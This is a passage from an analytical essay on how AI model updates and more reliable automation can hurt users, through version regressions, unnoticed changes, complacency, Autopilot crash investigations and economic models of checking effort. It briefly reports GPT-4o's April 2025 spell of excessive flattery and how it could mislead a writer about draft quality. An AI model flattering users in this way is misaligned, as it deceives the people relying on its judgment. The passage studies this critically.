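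Xu and Wu chose tests that these models neither pass nor fail completely, so the changes are probably larger than in everyday use. Some changes would matter only to certain users. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's decline in following instructions disappears under a scoring rule that allows small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might not notice these differences, but they could break a program that requires an exact layout.

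The study doesn't show whether the new errors are concentrated in particular kinds of task, as they are in the hospital example. If they are scattered, someone who delegates a wide mix of questions will get roughly the average change. Someone who delegates only questions that the old model answered reliably would still lose a little, and would find it harder to learn where the errors are.

A provider could try to predict the new errors and send those requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signs in updates of small open models. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, answers the old model had been unsure about were more likely to go wrong after the update. On one of the two programming tests, the old model's confidence predicted new errors little better than chance. Sending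 the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model fixed some errors but lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of the three cases that Sheng and Lu describe in detail showed a clear net gain.

### Whether users notice

Users who know that a system has changed can test it again before trusting it, but they may learn little from a few tests. Xu and Wu simulated a user who asks each question once before an update and once after. This user would have seen a right answer turn wrong for only 43% of the questions on which the system had reliably got worse. Only half of the answers that turned from right to wrong were on those questions, and many of the others reflected ordinary variation between attempts.

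People also tend to expect updates to help. In an experiment reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an AI that was playing a simple game, then judged whether the updated version played better. They tended to assume it did, even though the researchers had warned them that an update could make the AI worse. They judged more accurately after watching the two versions play side by side in a situation where their scores differed most. Because the participants' own corrections had led to each update, they may have been more optimistic than users of a commercial product would be.

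Without feedback, users may not adjust at all. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback relied on an assistant as much after repeated use as at the start. Doctors often don't know what an update has changed, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that this makes them rely on outdated beliefs for longer.

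An unnoticed update can still help. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people use face recognition to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. The system switched at random and without notice between an old model and a much better one. Participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous photograph and were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

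Participants found 63% of the correct matches in the new model's search results, compared with 56% in the old model's, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. They were about as likely as before to accept a wrong match. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement marginal, but the 63% and 56% leave out correct matches that the model failed to retrieve. In a separate test, the new model retrieved 76% of all correct matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying each model's retrieval rate by the share participants found suggests that they found roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old. They benefited without noticing the change, perhaps because they compared the faces themselves and didn't depend on knowing where the model was weak.

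### When a familiar model is replaced

Old habits can also limit what users gain from a better model without making them worse off. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*) randomly assigned 1,893 people to use OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. Each person made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it in words. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer. Running the DALL-E 2 users' descriptions through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that improvement. The other half came from DALL-E 3 users writing descriptions that suited the newer model.

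None of the participants switched models, so the experiment doesn't show how long old habits last. But it suggests that someone who kept writing for DALL-E 2 would still have benefited from the update. Participants could see at once how close each image was to the target, which made it easier to adapt than when errors are hidden. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a feature that rewrote their descriptions without their knowledge. The feature was supposed to improve the images, but it removed 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2.

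The best-known replacement of a chatbot model led to many complaints but few measurements of its effects on users. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It brought GPT-4o back after users objected. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses to the new model, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

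A user who misses GPT-4o's warmth may be worse off by their own standards, but not because they misjudged what to delegate. Other users described losses closer to the doctor's. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users say they had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around them, and that GPT-5 was less reliable for complex professional tasks. One Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction, and complained that GPT-5 made things up and commented on a story it clearly hadn't read.

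I would not treat these accounts as evidence that GPT-5 made its users' work worse. People who were content had less reason to post, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made fewer factual errors. Users' impressions can also be wrong. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and found that empathy had not changed. It appears to be the first published study to measure such claims. Nobody seems to have measured how the quality of people's own work changed when a chatbot or coding model they relied on was replaced.

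Complaints are also a poor guide to the harm in the hospital example. The people who complained had noticed a change, so they could check the new model's work or stop using it. Users who notice nothing are most at risk, and they have no reason to complain.

An earlier update to GPT-4o shows how a change in style can also affect delegation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that the model began to flatter users excessively in April 2025 and that OpenAI reversed the change after a week. Many users reported that the flattery made the model unusable. But if the change had been milder, a writer who had learned that GPT-4o's approval usually meant a draft was ready could have sent out weak drafts without suspecting that the approval had become less reliable.

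Going back to the old model could hurt some users. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* compares models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one standard method, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgments wrong, while going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the judgments Llama 3.1 got right. Users who had never adjusted to the new version might still do better with the old one, but those who had learned to rely on the new one would face a second, more disruptive change.

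## Reduced attention to reliable automation

An update that only reduces a system's errors can still hurt users, because they may watch the system less closely and miss more of the errors that remain. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has seemed reliable.

Automation bias is a related mistake, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. When software screens prescriptions for dangerous doses, a complacent pharmacist stops reading the ones it passes. A pharmacist with automation bias reads a prescription, doubts the dose, and dispenses it anyway because the software raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats the two as overlapping because both depend on where people direct their attention.

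Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose an assistant writes summaries that take a minute each to check, and an unnoticed mistake costs the user an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one summary in 60 contains a mistake. If an update cuts the rate from one in 20 to one in 200, a well-informed user stops checking. Mistakes that they used to catch now get past them, but these cost only 18 seconds per summary on average, and the user saves a minute. Someone who stops checking when the true rate is still one in 30 loses two minutes per summary to save one, and that is complacency. (The next section covers economic models of this choice.)

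### Why people watch reliable systems badly

Better automation may make its human supervisors worse at their job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued this about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

Reliable automation is hard to monitor because so little happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

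Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without use, and because someone who has only been watching doesn't know in detail what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automation that rarely fails gives operators almost no practice at taking over, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training.

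Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. In its two experiments, 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first experiment, which had 24 participants. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges moved out of position. The automation usually detected and corrected this. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers had told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they would have to catch what it missed.

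The automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block for one group of participants, and alternated between good and bad blocks for another. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was much worse than the alternating group at catching the automation's failures. The alternating group caught more than 80% of them after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

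The automation was about equally reliable on average in both groups, so this comparison suggests that steady performance makes people inattentive but isn't evidence that better performance does. A second comparison, within the constant group, comes closer to testing the effect of better performance. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half the participants and only 9 for the other half. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in how well the two halves spotted the malfunctions it missed. But with 24 people split four ways, the experiment could have failed to detect quite a large difference.

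The 1993 paper also reports that people watched the gauges very well when they had nothing else to do, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. The problem seems to arise when other tasks compete for attention, and the attention given to those tasks isn't necessarily wasted. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, automating the steering made participants better at watching the gauges, although the advantage faded with practice. When they took a task back after ten minutes, they did it about as well as before.

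Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Participants in the flight simulator knew that the automation would sometimes fail, so they can't have missed things because they believed it was perfect. They may have underestimated how often it failed, or overestimated how well they could monitor it while doing two other tasks. Either mistake can lead to misjudged delegation. Someone who plans to supervise a system constantly, and doesn't foresee that their attention will drift, may hand over a task they would otherwise have kept.

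### When fewer failures outweigh less attention

The number of errors that get past a user is the number of failures times the share of them that the user misses. Let f be the failure rate and m the miss rate. An improvement that lowers the failure rate from f₁ to f₂ lets more errors through only when

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} > \frac{f_1}{f_2}$$

If an update halves the failures, the miss rate has to double just to cancel the improvement. The table shows some invented cases.

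| System | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share the user misses | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| New | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| New | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| New | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Much better | 15 | 100% | 15 |

A miss rate can't exceed 100%, which limits the harm complacency can do. The old system's user misses 20% of failures. If an update removes more than 80% of failures, fewer get past the user than before, even if the user stops checking entirely. Complacency can outweigh an improvement only if the update removes a smaller share of failures than the user used to catch. Careful users can therefore lose the most, as with updates that move errors to new places.

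In the flight simulator, the less reliable of the two constant-reliability systems failed 7 times per block and the more reliable one failed twice. Participants would have missed more failures with the more reliable system only if their miss rate had been more than 3.5 times as high as with the other. The experiment found no significant difference between the two miss rates.

More failures could go undetected with a steady system than with an erratic one, even if the steady system fails less often. The alternating automation failed 4.5 times per block on average, and after the fourth block participants missed fewer than 20% of those failures, or less than one per block. The constant automation failed only twice in every block, but more failures would have gone undetected if participants missed more than 45% of them, which is plausible given how low the constant group's detection rate stayed.

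A higher miss rate doesn't prove that people have become less attentive. Suppose 80 of the old system's 100 failures are obvious and 20 are subtle, and the user catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. An update that fixes 50 obvious failures doubles the miss rate from 20% to 40%, even though the user is as careful as before and misses the same 20 errors. To measure complacency, an experimenter would have to plant the same errors in both versions.

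Each failure that remains after an update may also do more harm, either because it is more serious than the ones the update removed or because nobody is ready to deal with it. If each undetected error does 50% more harm than before, halving the number of failures still increases total harm when the miss rate rises by more than a third. This harm has to be weighed against the time users save by checking less.

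### When automation does more of the job

A system can also improve by taking over more steps of a task, which researchers call a higher degree of automation (DOA). A navigation aid that chooses the route has a higher degree of automation than one that only shows the traffic. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote. It found that with more automation, people did better and had less work to do while the automation worked, but did worse and were less aware of what was going on when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

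The meta-analysis measured how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. The decline after breakdowns was most consistent when automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do, with a value of −0.90 in a small group of experiments. An assistant that used to only compare flights makes the same kind of change when it starts booking them.

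These figures don't measure the size of the gains and losses, so they can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses. The balance depends partly on how often the automation fails. If a higher degree of automation is worth $10 an hour while it works but makes each breakdown $500 more costly, it pays for itself as long as breakdowns are more than 50 hours apart. Making the same automation more reliable helps unless people's responses to breakdowns worsen faster than breakdowns become rarer.

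Most of the 18 experiments used students, but *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. With more automation, they were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning warn against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

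Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this study never failed. The crews had to deal with a valve that wouldn't close, while the computer guiding them through the procedures kept working. It isn't surprising that a working aid helps people handle a fault somewhere else. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. It tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew what those readings were. The crews also reported more trouble keeping track of events as automation increased.

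The reply is convincing about what the experiment tested, but it doesn't establish that the lumberjack effect occurs among professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and consider the question open. Most people who delegate everyday tasks to an AI have no training in supervising it, so they are more like the students than the crews.

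### Driver assistance

Driving provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one in front, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The investigators excluded about half of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data.

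They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering, and the car left the road. NHTSA concluded there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse had apparently played a part.

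NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on braking, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had passed the checks that Tesla then used to make sure they were paying attention.

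Autopilot's design may have made matters worse. When drivers tried to adjust the steering themselves, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering on their own. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

The investigation found that many drivers who crashed weren't watching the road. Because it covers only crashes, it doesn't show that Autopilot made drivers worse off. Drivers without any assistance also hit things they should have seen, and the data leaves out anyone who avoided a crash thanks to Autopilot.

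To settle the question, researchers would need crash rates with and without the system on similar roads. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data leave Autopilot's crash rate uncertain. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

Studies of drivers' attention are also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), suggests one reason for the disagreement. Drivers of automated cars became less aware of the situation than manual drivers if they took up other tasks. Similarly, people in the flight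 simulator missed failures only when they had other things to do.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot for a software update to its controls and warnings. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received it by January 2026. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the update was enough.

The regulator is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision. The inquiry concerns the system's failure to warn drivers when sun glare or fog obscures its cameras' view. Electrek reports that it covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Bainbridge had argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a car gives no sign of a problem, even a fairly attentive driver may see no reason to take over.

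Some drivers are not attentive at all. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of both systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). If a driver used to catch 95% of dangerous failures and now misses all of them because they are asleep, the system would have to fail 20 times less often to keep them as safe as before.

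New crashes continue to appear in federal records. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

A crash that happens with driver assistance switched on isn't necessarily caused by complacency. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) said the car was reportedly using driver assistance. Federal investigators later found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

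### Wrong answers from language models

People often use automation because it does a job better than they can, and then have to judge whether it did the job properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Users of language models now face the same task whenever they ask about something they don't know.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, using the same questions for both. The questions tested knowledge, reasoning, understanding of long texts and the ability to detect deception. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini's answers were right 69% of the time, and the majority answer among the people was right 50% of the time. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

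These figures imply that people would have known the right answer to only about 29% of the questions the model got wrong. Someone who checked the model by working out each answer alone would have missed about 71% of its errors, however attentive they were. The real miss rate could be lower, because spotting a mistake is often easier than finding the right answer unaided.

If users already miss 71% of the model's errors, complacency can't raise that share by much. An update that removed 30% of the errors would then reduce the number that get through even if users stopped checking altogether, from 71 to 70 for every 100 errors the old model made. Complacency is a greater danger on tasks that users can check well, such as summarizing a document they have read or making a purchase they could easily have made themselves.

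Xu and colleagues also tested whether seeing the model's suggestions helps people. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained mainly by adopting the model's right answers rather than by rejecting its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

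Even so, the wrong suggestions did not make people less accurate overall than when they answered alone. Strong automation bias should have lowered their accuracy on those questions. One explanation is that few people knew the answers anyway, so there were few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. Another is that people saw two answers, and the second may sometimes have been right when the first was wrong.

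In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, too, some of the participants who accepted wrong answers may have been careless, but others probably couldn't tell that the answers were wrong. Because Xu and colleagues tested only one model, their results don't show whether people check a more accurate model less carefully.

GPT-5-mini's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it was a poor guide for users who want to save effort by checking only low-confidence answers.

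## Cutting back on checking as a sensible choice and as a mistake

Attention can drift unintentionally, as it did in the flight simulator, but people also decide how much to check. If they know how good an AI is, an improvement can lead them to check so much less that they make more mistakes, and they can still be better off because they save effort. But if they overrate the AI, the harm from the extra mistakes can outweigh the benefit of the saved effort.

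### Lower accuracy and a better-off user

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who decides which applicants to interview. An AI gives each applicant a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Good applicants' scores follow the density $as^{a-1}$, which favors high scores, and the other applicants' scores follow its mirror image. At $a=1$ the scores are pure noise, and they become more reliable as $a$ rises. If half of all applicants are good, an applicant with a score of $s$ is good with probability

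$$P=\frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1}+(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

The recruiter can go by the score or read the application closely. Reading always reveals the right answer, but the recruiter considers the effort as bad as a fraction C of a mistake. At C = 0.2, reading five applications is as bad as making one mistake. The recruiter knows how reliable the scores are. Going by the score leads to a mistake with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller, so they read an application only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

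In the table, C is 0.2 and the payoff is the share of correct decisions minus the cost of reading. The figures are calculated from the model rather than taken from the paper.

| AI's accuracy alone | Applications read | Recruiter's accuracy | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 88% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
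| 94% | 12% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

When a useless AI improves to 75% accuracy, the recruiter goes from no mistakes to four in every 100 applications. But they also skip 40 readings, which saves effort worth eight correct decisions, so they gain on balance.

Dell'Acqua proves that accuracy dips like this in general. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they read everything, or with a perfect one, because they need to read nothing. Any AI in between will sometimes give a wrong applicant a score so high that the recruiter doesn't look further. Dell'Acqua notes that if reading didn't always reveal the right answer, accuracy would still dip but end higher than it began.

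The recruiter's payoff never dips because, like any well-informed user, they could keep their old habits and do at least as well.

A wrong belief about the AI's accuracy removes this protection. Suppose the AI improves from useless to 75% accuracy, but the recruiter thinks it is right 97% of the time. They now read only 17% of the applications and get 83% of their decisions right. Their payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.79, so the improvement makes them slightly worse off. In this example, only a large misjudgment causes a loss. A recruiter who thinks the AI is right 94% of the time still gains a little, and the loss begins at about 95%.

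### The employer's problem

An improvement in the AI that helps a well-informed recruiter can hurt an employer who wants accurate decisions but doesn't have to make the recruiter's effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that this can happen even when both want the same result.

In a simple version of their model, an employee and an AI both look for a project that is worth 1 to the employer and 1 to the employee. The AI finds it with probability E. The employee can find it with probability e by making an effort that costs them e²/2. Their search matters only when the AI fails, so they choose e = 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them finds the project is then

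$$E+(1-E)^2$$

Without the AI, the employee always finds the project. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the chance of finding it drops to 75%, so the employer loses a quarter of the project's value. The employee gains, because their payoff after effort rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer an AI less reliable than the best available. The employer may sometimes want one whose choices the employee dislikes, because the employee will then work harder to avoid them.

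The employer could instead pay people to keep checking, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose checking an output takes effort worth 50 cents and always catches a mistake, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. Checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus only by the AI's error rate p, so the bonus must be at least $0.50/p. The minimum bonus is $10 if the AI errs once in 20 outputs and $100 if it errs once in 200. The employer pays this for every correct output, including the many that were already right before checking.

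Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes that pay only for accuracy may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative. An employer who could fine a worker $100 for each mistake would get the same effort and would rarely collect the fine.

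According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer facing this problem may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a single improvement in the AI can help the worker and hurt the employer. With the paper's default values, a worker does a task correctly 75% of the time, at an effort cost of 2. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. A worker who cannot check the AI's output keeps doing the task when the AI is right 60% of the time, but hands it over when the AI is right 65% of the time. This improvement leaves the worker 0.6 better off and the employer 2.0 worse off.

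Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to real data, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right for 17 patients, and the AI alone did so for 14. With the AI, the clinician did so for 15 and took about a third less time than when working alone. The difference of two patients could easily be chance. If it is real, trading accuracy for time may still have been sensible by the clinician's own standards, but the patients got less accurate diagnoses.

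Someone who delegates their own decisions is both employer and worker, so these conflicts disappear. But anyone who relies on a professional is in the employer's position. A client can end up worse off when their lawyer gets a better AI and checks its work less, even if the lawyer knows exactly how good the AI is.

### An experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the recruiter model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online platform. Each judged 44 job applications to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematical skill, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

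Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions included the accuracy of each recruiter's AI. Recruiters judged four applications without the AI and eight with it, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

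The table adds the effects that Dell’Acqua estimated for each AI to the averages for recruiters without one.

| AI | Correct decisions | Ten-point accuracy score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 | 8.1 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 | 8.7 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 | 8.2 | 74% |
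| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 | 8.1 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs "fell asleep at the wheel" and did worse than those with the weaker one, the 75% AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, a clear difference. They also clicked slightly more often to open parts of an application, but that difference could be due to chance.

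The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI decided correctly one percentage point more often, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. The ten-point score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, shows a larger gap of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Since the decisions were about equally accurate, much of that gap probably reflects how confident recruiters were when they were right or wrong.

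Even if the better AI did lower accuracy, its users probably gained. They saved about six minutes over the 32 applications, and that time was worth roughly $4 at their average hourly rate. A drop of one percentage point in accuracy is about a third of an application, which probably reduced their bonus of at most $20 by less than $4. This fits the model, in which the recruiter benefits and the employer bears the loss.

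Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters' corrections lowered the 85% AI's accuracy to 74.4%. Their changes to the 75% AI's answers made almost no difference. Collins argues that for a simple prediction task like this one, the employer should remove the recruiters rather than try to keep them alert.

On this reading, recruiters with the better AI delegated too little. Even those who had learned that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations. The model can't produce this result, because in it a recruiter who reads an application always judges it correctly. In the experiment, recruiters without AI got 28% of applications wrong, so reading was a poor way to correct an AI that was wrong only 15% of the time.

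Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. Dell'Acqua gave the groups different descriptions as well as different percentages, telling one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the words mattered more than the numbers. If so, a company might keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without making it any worse.

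The share of recommendations followed raises another doubt. If recruiters followed the 75% AI on only 53% of applications and still got 75.4% right, they must have overruled about 95% of its mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who got 28% of applications wrong when working alone.

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage mainly to experienced recruiters. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. But the 0.4-point estimate has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment can't establish that experience made a difference.

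### Overestimating what a larger model can do

In Qi and Wang's model, a worker uses an AI on one project after another. The worker knows the AI's size, or can infer it from the price or version, but overestimates how much size helps with their kind of work.

Each project starts with a fixed setup time t₀. The AI then completes it correctly with probability $1-e^{-\alpha s}$, where s is the AI's scale in logarithmic units and α measures how much scale helps. The worker can't tell whether the result is right without checking, so they spend the same time t checking and correcting every project. If the AI has failed, they fix the problem with probability $1-e^{-t}$. The project therefore succeeds with probability

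$$1-e^{-\alpha s-t}$$

Spending longer on each project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker wants as many successes as possible in a fixed number of hours, which means maximizing

$$R=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha s-t}}{t+t_0}$$

The best checking time $t$ solves $t+t_0+1=e^{\alpha s+t}$. Once $\alpha s$ reaches $\ln(1+t_0)$, the AI is good enough that the worker should stop checking. A worker who overestimates $\alpha$ makes the same calculation with too high a value.

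In Qi and Wang's Proposition 2, this worker checks too little and never does better than a well-informed one. If the overestimate is large enough, the worker's reward first rises with the AI's scale and then falls over part of the range. At some scales, the worker does worse than they would without any AI.

Dell'Acqua's recruiter gave up some accuracy in exchange for less effort. Here, the worker spends the saved time on more projects, so the reward already includes the value of that time, and the worker is worse off if the reward falls.

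Suppose setup takes one hour. The table shows successful projects per hour, calculated from the model, for workers who think α is twice its true value, equal to it, or half of it.

| AI's success rate alone | Worker who overestimates α twofold | Well-informed worker | Worker who underestimates α by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 18% | 0.338 | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| 29% | 0.293 | 0.382 | 0.376 |
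| 34% | 0.338 | 0.399 | 0.388 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| 63% | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.547 |
| 75% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Without AI, everyone spends 69 minutes on a project after setting it up. When the AI succeeds 18% of the time, the overestimating worker checks for 32 minutes, although 51 would be best. The AI's help still outweighs the mistake, and their reward peaks at about 0.338.

When the AI succeeds 29% of the time, this worker believes it succeeds half the time and stops checking. In 100 hours they complete 100 projects, of which 29 succeed. A well-informed worker would check each for 37 minutes and complete 62 projects, of which 38 would succeed. Without any AI, they would complete 47, and 32 would succeed.

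After that point the worker has no more checking to cut, so every improvement in the AI helps. They return to their earlier peak when the AI succeeds 34% of the time. From 50% onward nobody should be checking, so the overestimate does no harm.

The reward falls because each improvement raises the worker's estimate of αs by twice as much as it raises αs itself. With a one-hour setup, the worker must overestimate α by about 40% before any improvement can hurt them, and by about 81% before they can end up worse off than without AI. Even with a twofold overestimate, they do worse than without AI only while the AI's success rate is between about 27% and 32%. That range is narrow, but an update could still move the success rate into it.

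Employers can lose more than workers do. In Qi and Wang's model, the employer pays for the AI on every project, and the worker ignores this cost. The employer would therefore prefer more checking and fewer projects even if the worker's beliefs were correct. The disagreement widens when the worker overestimates the AI, and whenever this overestimation makes the number of successes fall as the AI improves, profit falls even faster.

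The paper has no experiment of its own. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 field experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that people overestimate AI. Experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster and afterward believed the tools had saved them time, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. This supports the idea that people can be worse off with AI and not notice. But the experiment compared working with and without AI, not with better and worse AI, and it doesn't show that the developers checked the AI's work too little.

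### Underestimating the AI

A worker who underestimates the AI keeps checking its work for too long. Under Qi and Wang's Proposition 3, this worker gains less from improvements in the AI than a well-informed one but never loses from them.

An improvement in the AI helps a worker who underestimates it in two ways. More of the AI's results are right, and the worker's estimate of the AI rises, so they check less. Because they were checking too much, the time they save is better spent on another project. In the opening section's formula, the direct and indirect effects are both positive for this worker, whereas the indirect effect is negative for a worker who overestimates the AI.

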